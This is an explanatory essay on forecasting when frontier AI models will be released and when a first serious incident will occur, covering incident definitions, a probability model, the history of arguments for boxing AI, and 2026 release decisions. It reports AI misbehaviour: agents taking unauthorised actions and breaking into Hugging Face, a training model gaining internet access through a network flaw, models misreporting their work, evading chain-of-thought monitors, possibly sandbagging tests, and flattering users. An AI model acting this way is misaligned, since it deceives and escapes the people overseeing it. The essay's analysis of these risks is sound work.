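# Whether AI systems will be released into the real world, and how soon an AI project could go wrong

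## What is being forecast: release, exposure and a first serious incident

People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) often want to know whether companies will release their most advanced systems outside controlled settings, and how soon one of those systems will cause a serious accident. The two questions are linked, because a system that hardly anyone uses has few chances to fail. They are still separate, because a system can do damage while its developer is testing it, and one with millions of users can run for years without killing anyone. Both forecasts also depend on the definitions of words such as "release" and "incident". Companies, legislators and journalists use these words differently, and the choice of definition can move a forecaster's date by many years.

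### What it means to release a model

A model is the core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers, using examples or a score for how well the model did a task. Testing, or evaluation, measures what the model can do and how it behaves. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. This matters for accidents because an agent takes actions itself, while a wrong answer on a screen usually does harm only when a person acts on it.

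Developers often use a new model internally, to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside has access, which is called internal deployment. Release begins when people outside the organisation can use the model. In a staged release, a developer might give access to a few chosen customers, then to everyone who pays, and pause between the steps to watch for harm. It might also release the model with open weights, which anyone can download, alter and run, and which the developer cannot recall.

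The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill on the most capable ("frontier") AI models that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in summer 2026, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so outside testers could run a model for months without it being deployed under the bill. The bill also treats publishing a model weight or adding a feature after the first release as a "substantial modification" if it changes the deployment enough to need a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

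According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, similarly proposes to governments that risk reports cover any model in internal use that is substantially riskier than the ones its developer serves to customers. Both provisions make sense only if a model can be dangerous before its release. A forecaster therefore learns little from whether a model has been released, and more from how many tasks it performs, what tools it uses, and whether its developer could still withdraw it.

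### Hazards, near misses and incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to give regulators in different countries a shared vocabulary. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates potential from actual harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident counts as serious only if it causes a death or a comparably severe form of those harms. The most severe category, an AI disaster, disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

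The same software fault can lead to a near miss, an incident or a serious incident. If a hospital system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a pharmacist notices, that is a near miss. If the patient takes the dose and is ill for a day, it is an incident, and if the patient dies, it is a serious incident.

The OECD wording is broader than a newspaper reader might expect. It covers harm that arises during development, before broad deployment, and it includes a "series of events", so many small incidents can together count as a serious one. Perset and Aranda also concede that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently.

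The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm. The list closely follows the OECD's, except that the rights clause omits the word "serious". Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, reports that under draft guidance from the European Commission, "serious harm" includes temporary impairment of a body structure or function, as well as conditions that require a hospital stay, so a broken arm would seem to qualify. That guidance covers high-risk systems, such as those in regulated uses. Freshfields notes that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report under a different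 article, which the draft does not address.

A newer American definition does not require harm. On 16 October 2026, the US standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), joined two security agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers who train and test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out their central term, the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. An event that comes close to this is a control near miss. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an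 executive order has told US agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence". The term does not mean that the agent is cleverer than people. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates in the AI system. An unauthorised payment or an unapproved message to an outsider would count, even if nobody lost anything by it.

The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed and exclude it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves a blind spot for the affected organisations. He sells security services, but the point holds, because a firm that loses its database loses the same data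 either way. The exclusion is sensible for the agencies' purpose, which was to define a category for agents that leave their task unprompted, but it makes the category a poor count of all AI accidents.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Some American bills set a high threshold for harm. Anthropic has pitched a draft to lawmakers that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. Headlines shortened this to "50 deaths", but the figure also includes serious injuries.

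Anthropic's own framework gives neither number. It refers to "significant death, injury, or damage" and recommends a definition in line with SB 53. That statute sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to an official analysis for the California Assembly. A previous Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill required more than 100 people. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds thresholds of similar size in all the American bills it compared.

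These laws use the number to define a risk that justifies precautions, and a forecaster who uses it to define an accident should know the conditions attached to it. The bill before the US House of Representatives uses the same figures but counts only harm from listed causes: help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's evasion of control. A dosing error that killed 60 patients would probably not count. The bill also excludes losses in share value from "property", so much of the damage from a market crash that a trading agent set off would not count either.

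| Term | Must someone suffer harm? | Smallest event that qualifies | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control incident | No | A significant uninstructed action that breaches task limits or human oversight | National Law Review |
| AI incident (OECD) | Yes | An injury, a rights violation or harm to property | Perset and Aranda |
| Serious incident (OECD) | Yes | One death, or a harm of similar gravity | Perset and Aranda |
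| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Yes, or a breach of rights law | One death, one serious injury, or one infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | DLA Piper |
| Harm named in SB 53 | Yes | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a listed cause | California Assembly |

The answer to "How soon?" differs in almost every row. Control incidents have already happened. By TechRadar's count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026. An accident with one death happened earlier, in March 2018, when an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The SB 53 figure is far higher, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* observes that none of the recent agent incidents caused catastrophic casualties or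 destruction worth billions of dollars. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about AI and still name dates many years apart if one had a single death in mind and the other a billion dollars in damage.

### Four factors and a probability

Once the threshold is fixed, the forecast becomes a question about a rate, and a rate is easier to argue about in pieces:

*expected serious incidents a year = consequential uses × fault rate × share of faults not caught × share of uncaught faults that are severe*

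Consequential uses are the occasions in a year on which a failure could hurt someone or cause them a loss. They measure exposure, and may be counted in runs, hours or miles, depending on the system. Release and adoption raise this number, but it also includes internal work and tests, since an agent with an open internet connection can reach outsiders whether or not its developer has "deployed" it. The fault rate is the share of those uses in which the system goes wrong, and it is hard to estimate for a system with few or no recorded accidents. The third factor depends on the people and software that can stop a fault from causing harm, like the pharmacist who catches the wrong dose. Severity depends largely on the surroundings. In Perset and Aranda's example, an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area.

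The product is an average, and it can be smaller than one. To turn it into a probability, suppose that a year holds *n* separate uses and that each has the same small chance *p* of ending in a serious incident. The chance that all of them pass safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is very nearly e^(−*np*), where e is about 2.718. Since *np* is the expected number of serious incidents, the chance of at least one is

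*1 − e^(−expected number)*

Some invented figures show how this behaves; they describe no real system. Let there be 1,000,000,000 consequential uses a year. One in 100,000 goes wrong, which makes 10,000 faults. People and software miss one fault in 100, so 100 get through, and one in 1,000 of those is severe:

*1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1*

The chance of at least one serious incident in the year is then about 10%. With ten times the use and nothing else changed, the expected number is 1 and the chance about 63%. (It falls short of certainty because an average of one a year leaves room for years with two or three and years with none.)

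The threshold for a serious incident determines the last factor, the share of uncaught faults that count as severe. If the threshold is lowered so that one in ten counts, the original billion uses produce ten serious incidents a year on average, even though the systems are just as reliable as before, and at least one incident a year is practically certain.

Growth in use matters as much for the date. If the expected number of serious incidents stays at 0.1 a year, the chance that a first one has occurred passes one half after about seven years. If use doubles every year, even if reliability stays the same, the expected number is 0.1 in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third, and the chance passes one half by the end of the third year.

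The same arithmetic shows that no one should claim much precision. If each of the four invented figures could be three times too high or too low, the expected number could be anywhere from about 0.001 to about 8, so a serious incident within the year could be anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty.

### When failures are not independent

The probability formula assumes independence, meaning that one use going wrong doesn't change the chance that the next will. This is roughly true of human drivers, since a lapse by one driver doesn't cause a crash in another city. Copies of an AI model are not independent, because they share the same weights and therefore the same flaws, and a faulty update can reach every user on the same day. Agents can also affect one another directly. In the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, several agents worked together and left each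 other messages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA account for this. National Law Review reports that when one agent breaks its limits, the agencies advise operators to pause similar agents and check them for the same failure. They also advise investigators to cross-check the facts with models from outside the family that produced the incident.

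If serious incidents tend to happen together, the same expected number per year means a lower chance of having any in a given year. If the expected number in the invented example stays at 0.1 a year but incidents arrive in batches of ten, batches come at a rate of 0.01 a year. The chance of any serious incident in a given year then falls from about 10% to about 1%. A long period without serious incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety when everyone runs the same model. Batches can also push small losses over a high threshold. A shared flaw that cost each of 20,000 firms $60,000 on one afternoon would do $1.2 billion of damage, and lawyers would have to decide whether that was a "single incident".

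Shared flaws can also undermine the checks. Many developers use one AI model to monitor another, but if both come from the same family, the monitor may miss the mistakes that the other model makes. If the monitor could not detect a tenth of the 10,000 faults in the example, but still caught 99% of the rest, about 1,090 faults would get through instead of 100. The chance of a serious incident within the year would rise from about 10% to about 66%.

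## The argument that a dangerous AI would be kept sealed off

An AI system that cannot reach anything outside its own computer has almost no consequential uses, so by the arithmetic above it should cause almost no serious incidents. Early writers on AI safety often proposed isolating a dangerous system this way. They expected, or at least hoped, that whoever built a machine much more capable than a person would see the danger, keep it isolated, and use it only to answer questions. If builders do this, many years could pass between the first dangerous system and the first serious accident.

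The argument depends on four premises:

- Builders recognise that a system is dangerous before they connect it to anything.
- A sealed system is useful enough to justify the cost of building it.
- Builders accept what they lose by sealing it, even when their rivals don't.
- They keep it sealed for as long as the danger lasts.

Critics also questioned whether any isolation would hold against a system far more capable than the people guarding it, but the answer matters only if people choose to isolate the system.

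### Simulated worlds and Oracles

The philosopher David Chalmers introduced the phrase "leakproof singularity" in a talk in October 2009. By "singularity" he meant a runaway process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. According to dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009), he considered four routes to it. He called direct programming "really hard" and learning "still hard", and he thought that a copy of a human brain would be difficult to extend. He thought the most likely route was simulated evolution, in which programs compete and reproduce inside a virtual world that people create, speed up and watch. Since the virtual world would also contain whatever evolved there, Chalmers argued that the most plausible route to very capable AI was also the safest.

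Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, not inside a simulated world. If Chalmers had been right about the route to AI, isolation would have taken developers very little effort, but with these models they have to do extra work to add it. He also advised keeping information about human beings away from the system, whereas developers train these models on vast amounts of it.

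By 2010 Chalmers had conceded that a perfectly leakproof system would be pointless, because people must at least observe a system to get anything from it, and many of the benefits would come from giving it more access. He still recommended isolating systems at first. Builders would study early systems in a virtual world, then allow limited communication, and connect them to the physical world only if they seemed benign. He noted that financial, intellectual and military competition might push builders to ignore such limits, and then set the problem aside. His proposal was therefore advice about what would be prudent, and only weakly supports a forecast of what companies would do.

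An "Oracle AI" would be more useful than a system that people merely watch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines it as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and finds that even a system this narrow would be hard to control. It could still be very useful, especially on problems where an answer is much easier to check than to find. Bostrom later pointed out that an Oracle could work as intended and still do harm, because it would give enormous power to whoever asked the questions.

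In a mailing-list message headed *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom also suggested that it might be easier to persuade users to ask an Oracle a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly AI that transforms the world. This compares only two precautions, and it could be true even if people would rather connect the system and sell it than take either one.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made a bolder prediction, which implied that nobody would need to seal off an AI. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was assessing the Singularity Institute. This charity was concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. He objected that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent.

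Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives so that a person can decide what to do. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, and has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another road. He distinguished tools, which have no aims and so need no containment, from an Oracle, which he took to be an agent with aims of its own behind a barrier.

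He believed that this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Practically all the software he knew of could run as a tool. He also suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting on one. If so, a programmer could leave out the acting step.

Some people had told Karnofsky that builders would choose agents anyway, to gain power before a rival did. He replied that letting a computer act in the world before one is very sure of it is conventionally considered extremely dangerous. He thought a programmer who did so would be acting out of shortsighted greed, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He didn't claim that nobody would try. He also allowed that people might give a tool more freedom to collect data, by skipping certain human reviews once the steps being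 reviewed had proved reliable. This suggests that a tool could become an agent through small, sensible steps, without any reckless programmer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered in the same year that Karnofsky was wrong about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without their owners' approval, stability control in cars acts without the driver's, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overlook such programs because they notice only the ones that require their input. Yudkowsky argued that in most of computing, human advice takes too much effort to get or adds too little. He also listed prominent AI researchers who had thought about the danger without arriving at tool AI, as evidence that builders were unlikely to settle on it unprompted. He doubted that an advisory system would be simple to build safely or that people could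 always check its advice. Biologists, for example, might have to trust its recommendation of a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer.

Yudkowsky's examples weaken Karnofsky's forecast more than his argument about safety. They show that software developers have no general habit of keeping a person in charge. But memory allocation and stability control are narrow tasks with well-understood failures, and engineers automated them because they could test them thoroughly.

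### The price of a human check

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern developed the point about cost into a general economic objection. The essay starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that as engineers speed up one part of a process, the other parts take up a growing share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process.

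An invented example shows why the pressure to remove human checks grows as the AI improves. Suppose a program needs nine minutes to analyse a case and a person needs one minute to approve the result. Removing the person would save a tenth of the time, which few firms would think worth the risk. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the analysis takes 5.4 seconds but the approval still takes 60, so removing the person would make the process about twelve times faster.

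Gwern's best evidence that the check can also lose its value comes from chess. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players left most of the moves to the program and picked among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess suits machines unusually well because its rules are fixed and every game has a clear result, so the same change might take far longer in medicine or law.

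Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. This is good evidence that trial and error helps in training, but it does little to support the case against isolation, because AlphaGo acted only inside a game, much as the programs in Chalmers's virtual world would have.

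The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to just talk. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting is unhelpful, and it leaves out the harm from accidents while it learns. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters or of many copies failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist everywhere.

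In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputed the picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals and proposed thinking of it as a comprehensive set of services. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expected narrow tools to win commercially despite the advantages of agents. Companies do sell AI by the task, but the market has not favoured narrow systems as that summary suggests it would. The most widely used chat products are general models, and their makers have kept adding ways for them to act.

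### What developers did with chat models

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it was close to being an Oracle. Its training data ended in 2021, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023) explains that by default it could draw only on those data. On 23 March 2023, less than four months after the launch, OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack, supplied the first plugins, and OpenAI added a web browser and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes.

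OpenAI wrote that "users have been asking for plugins since we launched ChatGPT," according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Offers Plugins For ChatGPT*. It also faced competition from Microsoft's new Bing search engine, which ran on OpenAI's own GPT-4 and already offered current web data. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) described the plugins as putting ChatGPT on a par with Bing.

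TechCrunch reported that OpenAI admitted a ChatGPT with web access might send fraudulent or spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and help people defraud others. The company said it had built in safeguards after testers inside and outside the firm tried to make the system misbehave. The code interpreter ran in a sandbox, a closed environment behind a firewall. The browser could request pages but not submit anything to them, according to BestHub's *How OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Plugins Transform AI Interaction*. The Decoder adds that only a small group got access at first, with priority for paying subscribers.

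Some of these limits were much stricter than others. OpenAI's own browser could only read, but the plugin from Zapier, a company that links business software, let ChatGPT carry out more than 50,000 kinds of action in over 5,000 applications, including writing and updating records, as the newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023) noted. Outsiders could also add their own connections. Willison (2023), a software developer, had built a plugin for querying databases by the day after the announcement.

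OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* presented the connections partly as a safety measure. It argued that a model with access to sources can give references, which help users check its answers and rely on it less blindly. OpenAI also wanted to study how plugins behaved in real use, including the safety problems they raised. Chalmers had recommended studying a system before connecting it, but OpenAI did some of its studying by connecting the system to a small number of people, because it thought real use would reveal problems that a laboratory would miss. That is a reasonable way to learn about small failures, but a bad one if the first failure could be very large.

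Control of a whole computer took longer. In October 2024, about 19 months after the first public release of its Claude models, Anthropic offered developers a test version that could read a screen, move the pointer and type. Anthropic advised developers to run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one, with few privileges and a restricted list of websites. In January 2025, a little over two years after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser on the customer's behalf and asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order.

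### How the premises fared

Builders publicly acknowledged dangers before they connected their models, but they connected them anyway. A defender of the old argument can fairly reply that the ChatGPT of 2023 was nothing like the machine Chalmers and Bostrom had in mind, and that a company might still seal off a system it truly feared. Recent decisions to withhold or restrict models show that developers will sometimes give up revenue over a safety concern. But a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, with tools, so withholding is much weaker than sealing. Models also improve gradually. By the time one is clearly dangerous, its developer's customers and staff may have spent years building their work around connected versions, and isolation would mean taking away something they rely on.

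The premise about usefulness was half right. ChatGPT attracted a huge audience when it could only answer questions, so a system that only answers can be worth building. But ChatGPT's success created demand for more access, and the premise that has held up worst is that builders would resist such demand while rivals gave way to it. Isolation lasts only if everyone with a comparable model maintains it. The safety FAQ *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?* notes that an Oracle's code may be easy to modify into a full agent, and that recent developers have been "quite willing to attach them to the internet". *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), a LessWrong post looking back after eleven years, credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the chat models early on but judged that Gwern's prediction was winning. Later launches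 of computer control strengthen that verdict.

Temporary isolation has survived much better. Developers still run some training and testing in closed environments, although the limits on several of these failed in 2026. They also seal off parts of a product. OpenAI, for example, confined the model's code to a sandbox while the same model had access to the web. Asking users for confirmation preserves something of Karnofsky's tool, at least until they begin to approve everything without reading it. For a forecaster, such isolation is a delay. With ChatGPT, it lasted less than four months for web access and about two years for control of a browser, and OpenAI, which had built the model, ended it both times.

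## How developers decide to release, restrict or hold back a model

When OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web in 2023, it had no published rule about which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. The largest developers now have such rules in what they call safety frameworks, which set out what the company will test, which results count as dangerous, and what protection it must add before going further. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies write their own frameworks and can amend them, so a forecaster learns more from what they did with particular models than from the wording.

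### From capability tests to launch

The process starts with tests of what the model can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it ran five tests of whether the model could speed up AI research, according to the blogger thezvi, who quotes the system card (the safety report OpenAI published with the model). In one test, the model has to work out why an OpenAI experiment failed, using the experiment's code and logs. In others, it has to shorten the training of a small language model, or improve an already trained model within fixed limits on time and computing power.

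Outside groups also test models, and their results sometimes differ from the developer's. OpenAI's own biology tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, the previous release, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

Staff then compare the results with the framework's thresholds. OpenAI uses two main levels, High and Critical. The 2025 version of its framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above the figures in California's SB 53. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one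 that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The tests produce scores but the thresholds are written descriptions, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores mean it fits the description.

A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what customers do with it. Under the 2025 framework, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI found that users could more easily talk GPT-6.2 Astra out of its restrictions (a "jailbreak"), and changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. Thezvi judges that this fixed only part of the problem.

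A developer can also sell a model widely while limiting its most dangerous abilities to very few people. Most customers of GPT-6.2 Astra get a version that refuses a good deal of hacking work. OpenAI planned to limit a version with fewer refusals to a smaller group that it approves separately, under a programme named Daybreak Red.

After launch, a company can widen access to a model or withdraw it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November 2026 and began offering a conversational version of Sol in ChatGPT six days later, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). Companies withdraw models less often. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Some testers had felt before launch that something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the measured results and a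 trial with users looked good.

OpenAI has become more open about how little passing a test proves. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), the company explained in an article of 3 December 2026 that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise a test and adapt to it. OpenAI now combines such tests with monitoring of real work and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In a recent OpenAI study, models that reasoned more about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

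### Who makes the decision

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026). Under its 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision. Since 2024, a board committee has also had the authority to delay a launch.

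Outside evaluators have gained access to unreleased models but little control over whether they are released. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire study OpenAI's unreleased models, training data or monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. METR, for example, will examine alignment (whether a model does what people intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from scores. The evaluators can publicly report problems they find, but ITPro mentions no power to stop a launch. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment it signed with other companies in September.

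The law mostly requires developers to disclose information and keep their own promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on a new model when they release it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its framework, but the developer decides what goes into it. The European Commission has a stronger power. Since August 2026, it has been able to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine one that refuses. This power applies to the European market, so it can't stop a company from releasing the model elsewhere or using it internally.

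Courts can act after something has gone wrong. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in late 2026, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act before a launch.

### Six decisions

| Model | Date | Reason the developer gave | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
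| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Possible misuse, such as fake news and spam | About nine months for the largest version | OpenAI released four sizes in turn, all with open weights |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Time for safety testing and further training | About seven months after the initial training | Launch to paying subscribers and developers on a waiting list |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | No date for general access | Access for selected organisations only |
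| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical level in cybersecurity | 27 days from OpenAI's first public warning to launch | Launch with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Straying beyond its task and misreporting its work | Indefinite | OpenAI shelved it before its planned October launch |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Stronger safeguards after GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Launch with restricted access for hacking work |

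GPT-2 was the weakest model but had the longest completed delay. It could write a few plausible paragraphs, and OpenAI, which had no commercial product that depended on it, held back the full version for about nine months while looking for signs of misuse. GPT-6 Astra was far more capable, and OpenAI released it two days after designating it Critical. The two delays aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI had assessed Astra for weeks before the announcement and had much better safeguards than in 2019. GPT-2's weights were also open, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model once it was released. Still, there is no sign in this short record that delays get longer as models become more dangerous.

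GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of the model's own behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that in testing the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI chose to put the work into later models.

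The next one arrived quickly. Bloomberg (2026) described GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work. The card contains several uncomfortable findings, which thezvi quotes:

- **Self-improvement:** it is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High level for speeding up AI research. OpenAI warns that a model doing such work could corrupt the research on which later safety decisions rely.
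- **Honesty:** it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.
- **Monitoring:** it showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work. It then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that was worse at one aspect of honest reporting than the model already on sale. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, since GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company strengthened its monitoring. But outsiders can't check whether both models were held to the same standard. For a forecaster, the episode counts as a delay of about seven weeks rather than the end of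 a product line.

### Why companies keep releasing models

The obvious reason to release a model is money. OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its rival Anthropic was days away from listing its shares, according to Bloomberg. Investors pay such prices because they expect large future sales. A company that keeps its best model to itself can still earn money from older ones, but only until a competitor sells something better.

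Competition has already changed developers' rules for holding back models. Anthropic had pledged to pause the development of more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is coherent, because if a careful company pauses, a careless one may take the lead. But a company in a close race has no significant lead, so the new promise is weakest when the pressure to release is greatest. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets it relax some safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

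Open-weight developers add to the pressure to release models. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability, a company that withholds a similar one prevents little harm and still loses sales. This gives companies no reason to release a model far ahead of the open ones, so it does more to shorten the time they withhold a model than to stop them from withholding it at all.

Some people also argue for release on safety grounds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the strongest case for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can find and repair weaknesses in computer systems before hacking abilities become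 widely available. This is a good argument for giving hospitals, banks and software makers early access to a model, but a much weaker one for releasing it to everyone. It therefore fits better with access for selected organisations, as with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI took a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

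Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The company told TechCrunch that it made the decision independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

These pauses were short, and none took an existing product off the market. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but outsiders can't easily measure it. The changes that came with the pauses may matter more. OpenAI no longer gives its most advanced models access to the live internet during training, and it has built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds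 of an order, according to IT之家.

OpenAI also wants a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce written safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, though it treats safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation as a distant aim. A company that only has to stop when it finds a danger can carry on if its tests are too poor to find one. Requiring it to show first that a model is safe enough would prevent this. OpenAI expects the new process to slow its releases.

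### Calls for a common limit

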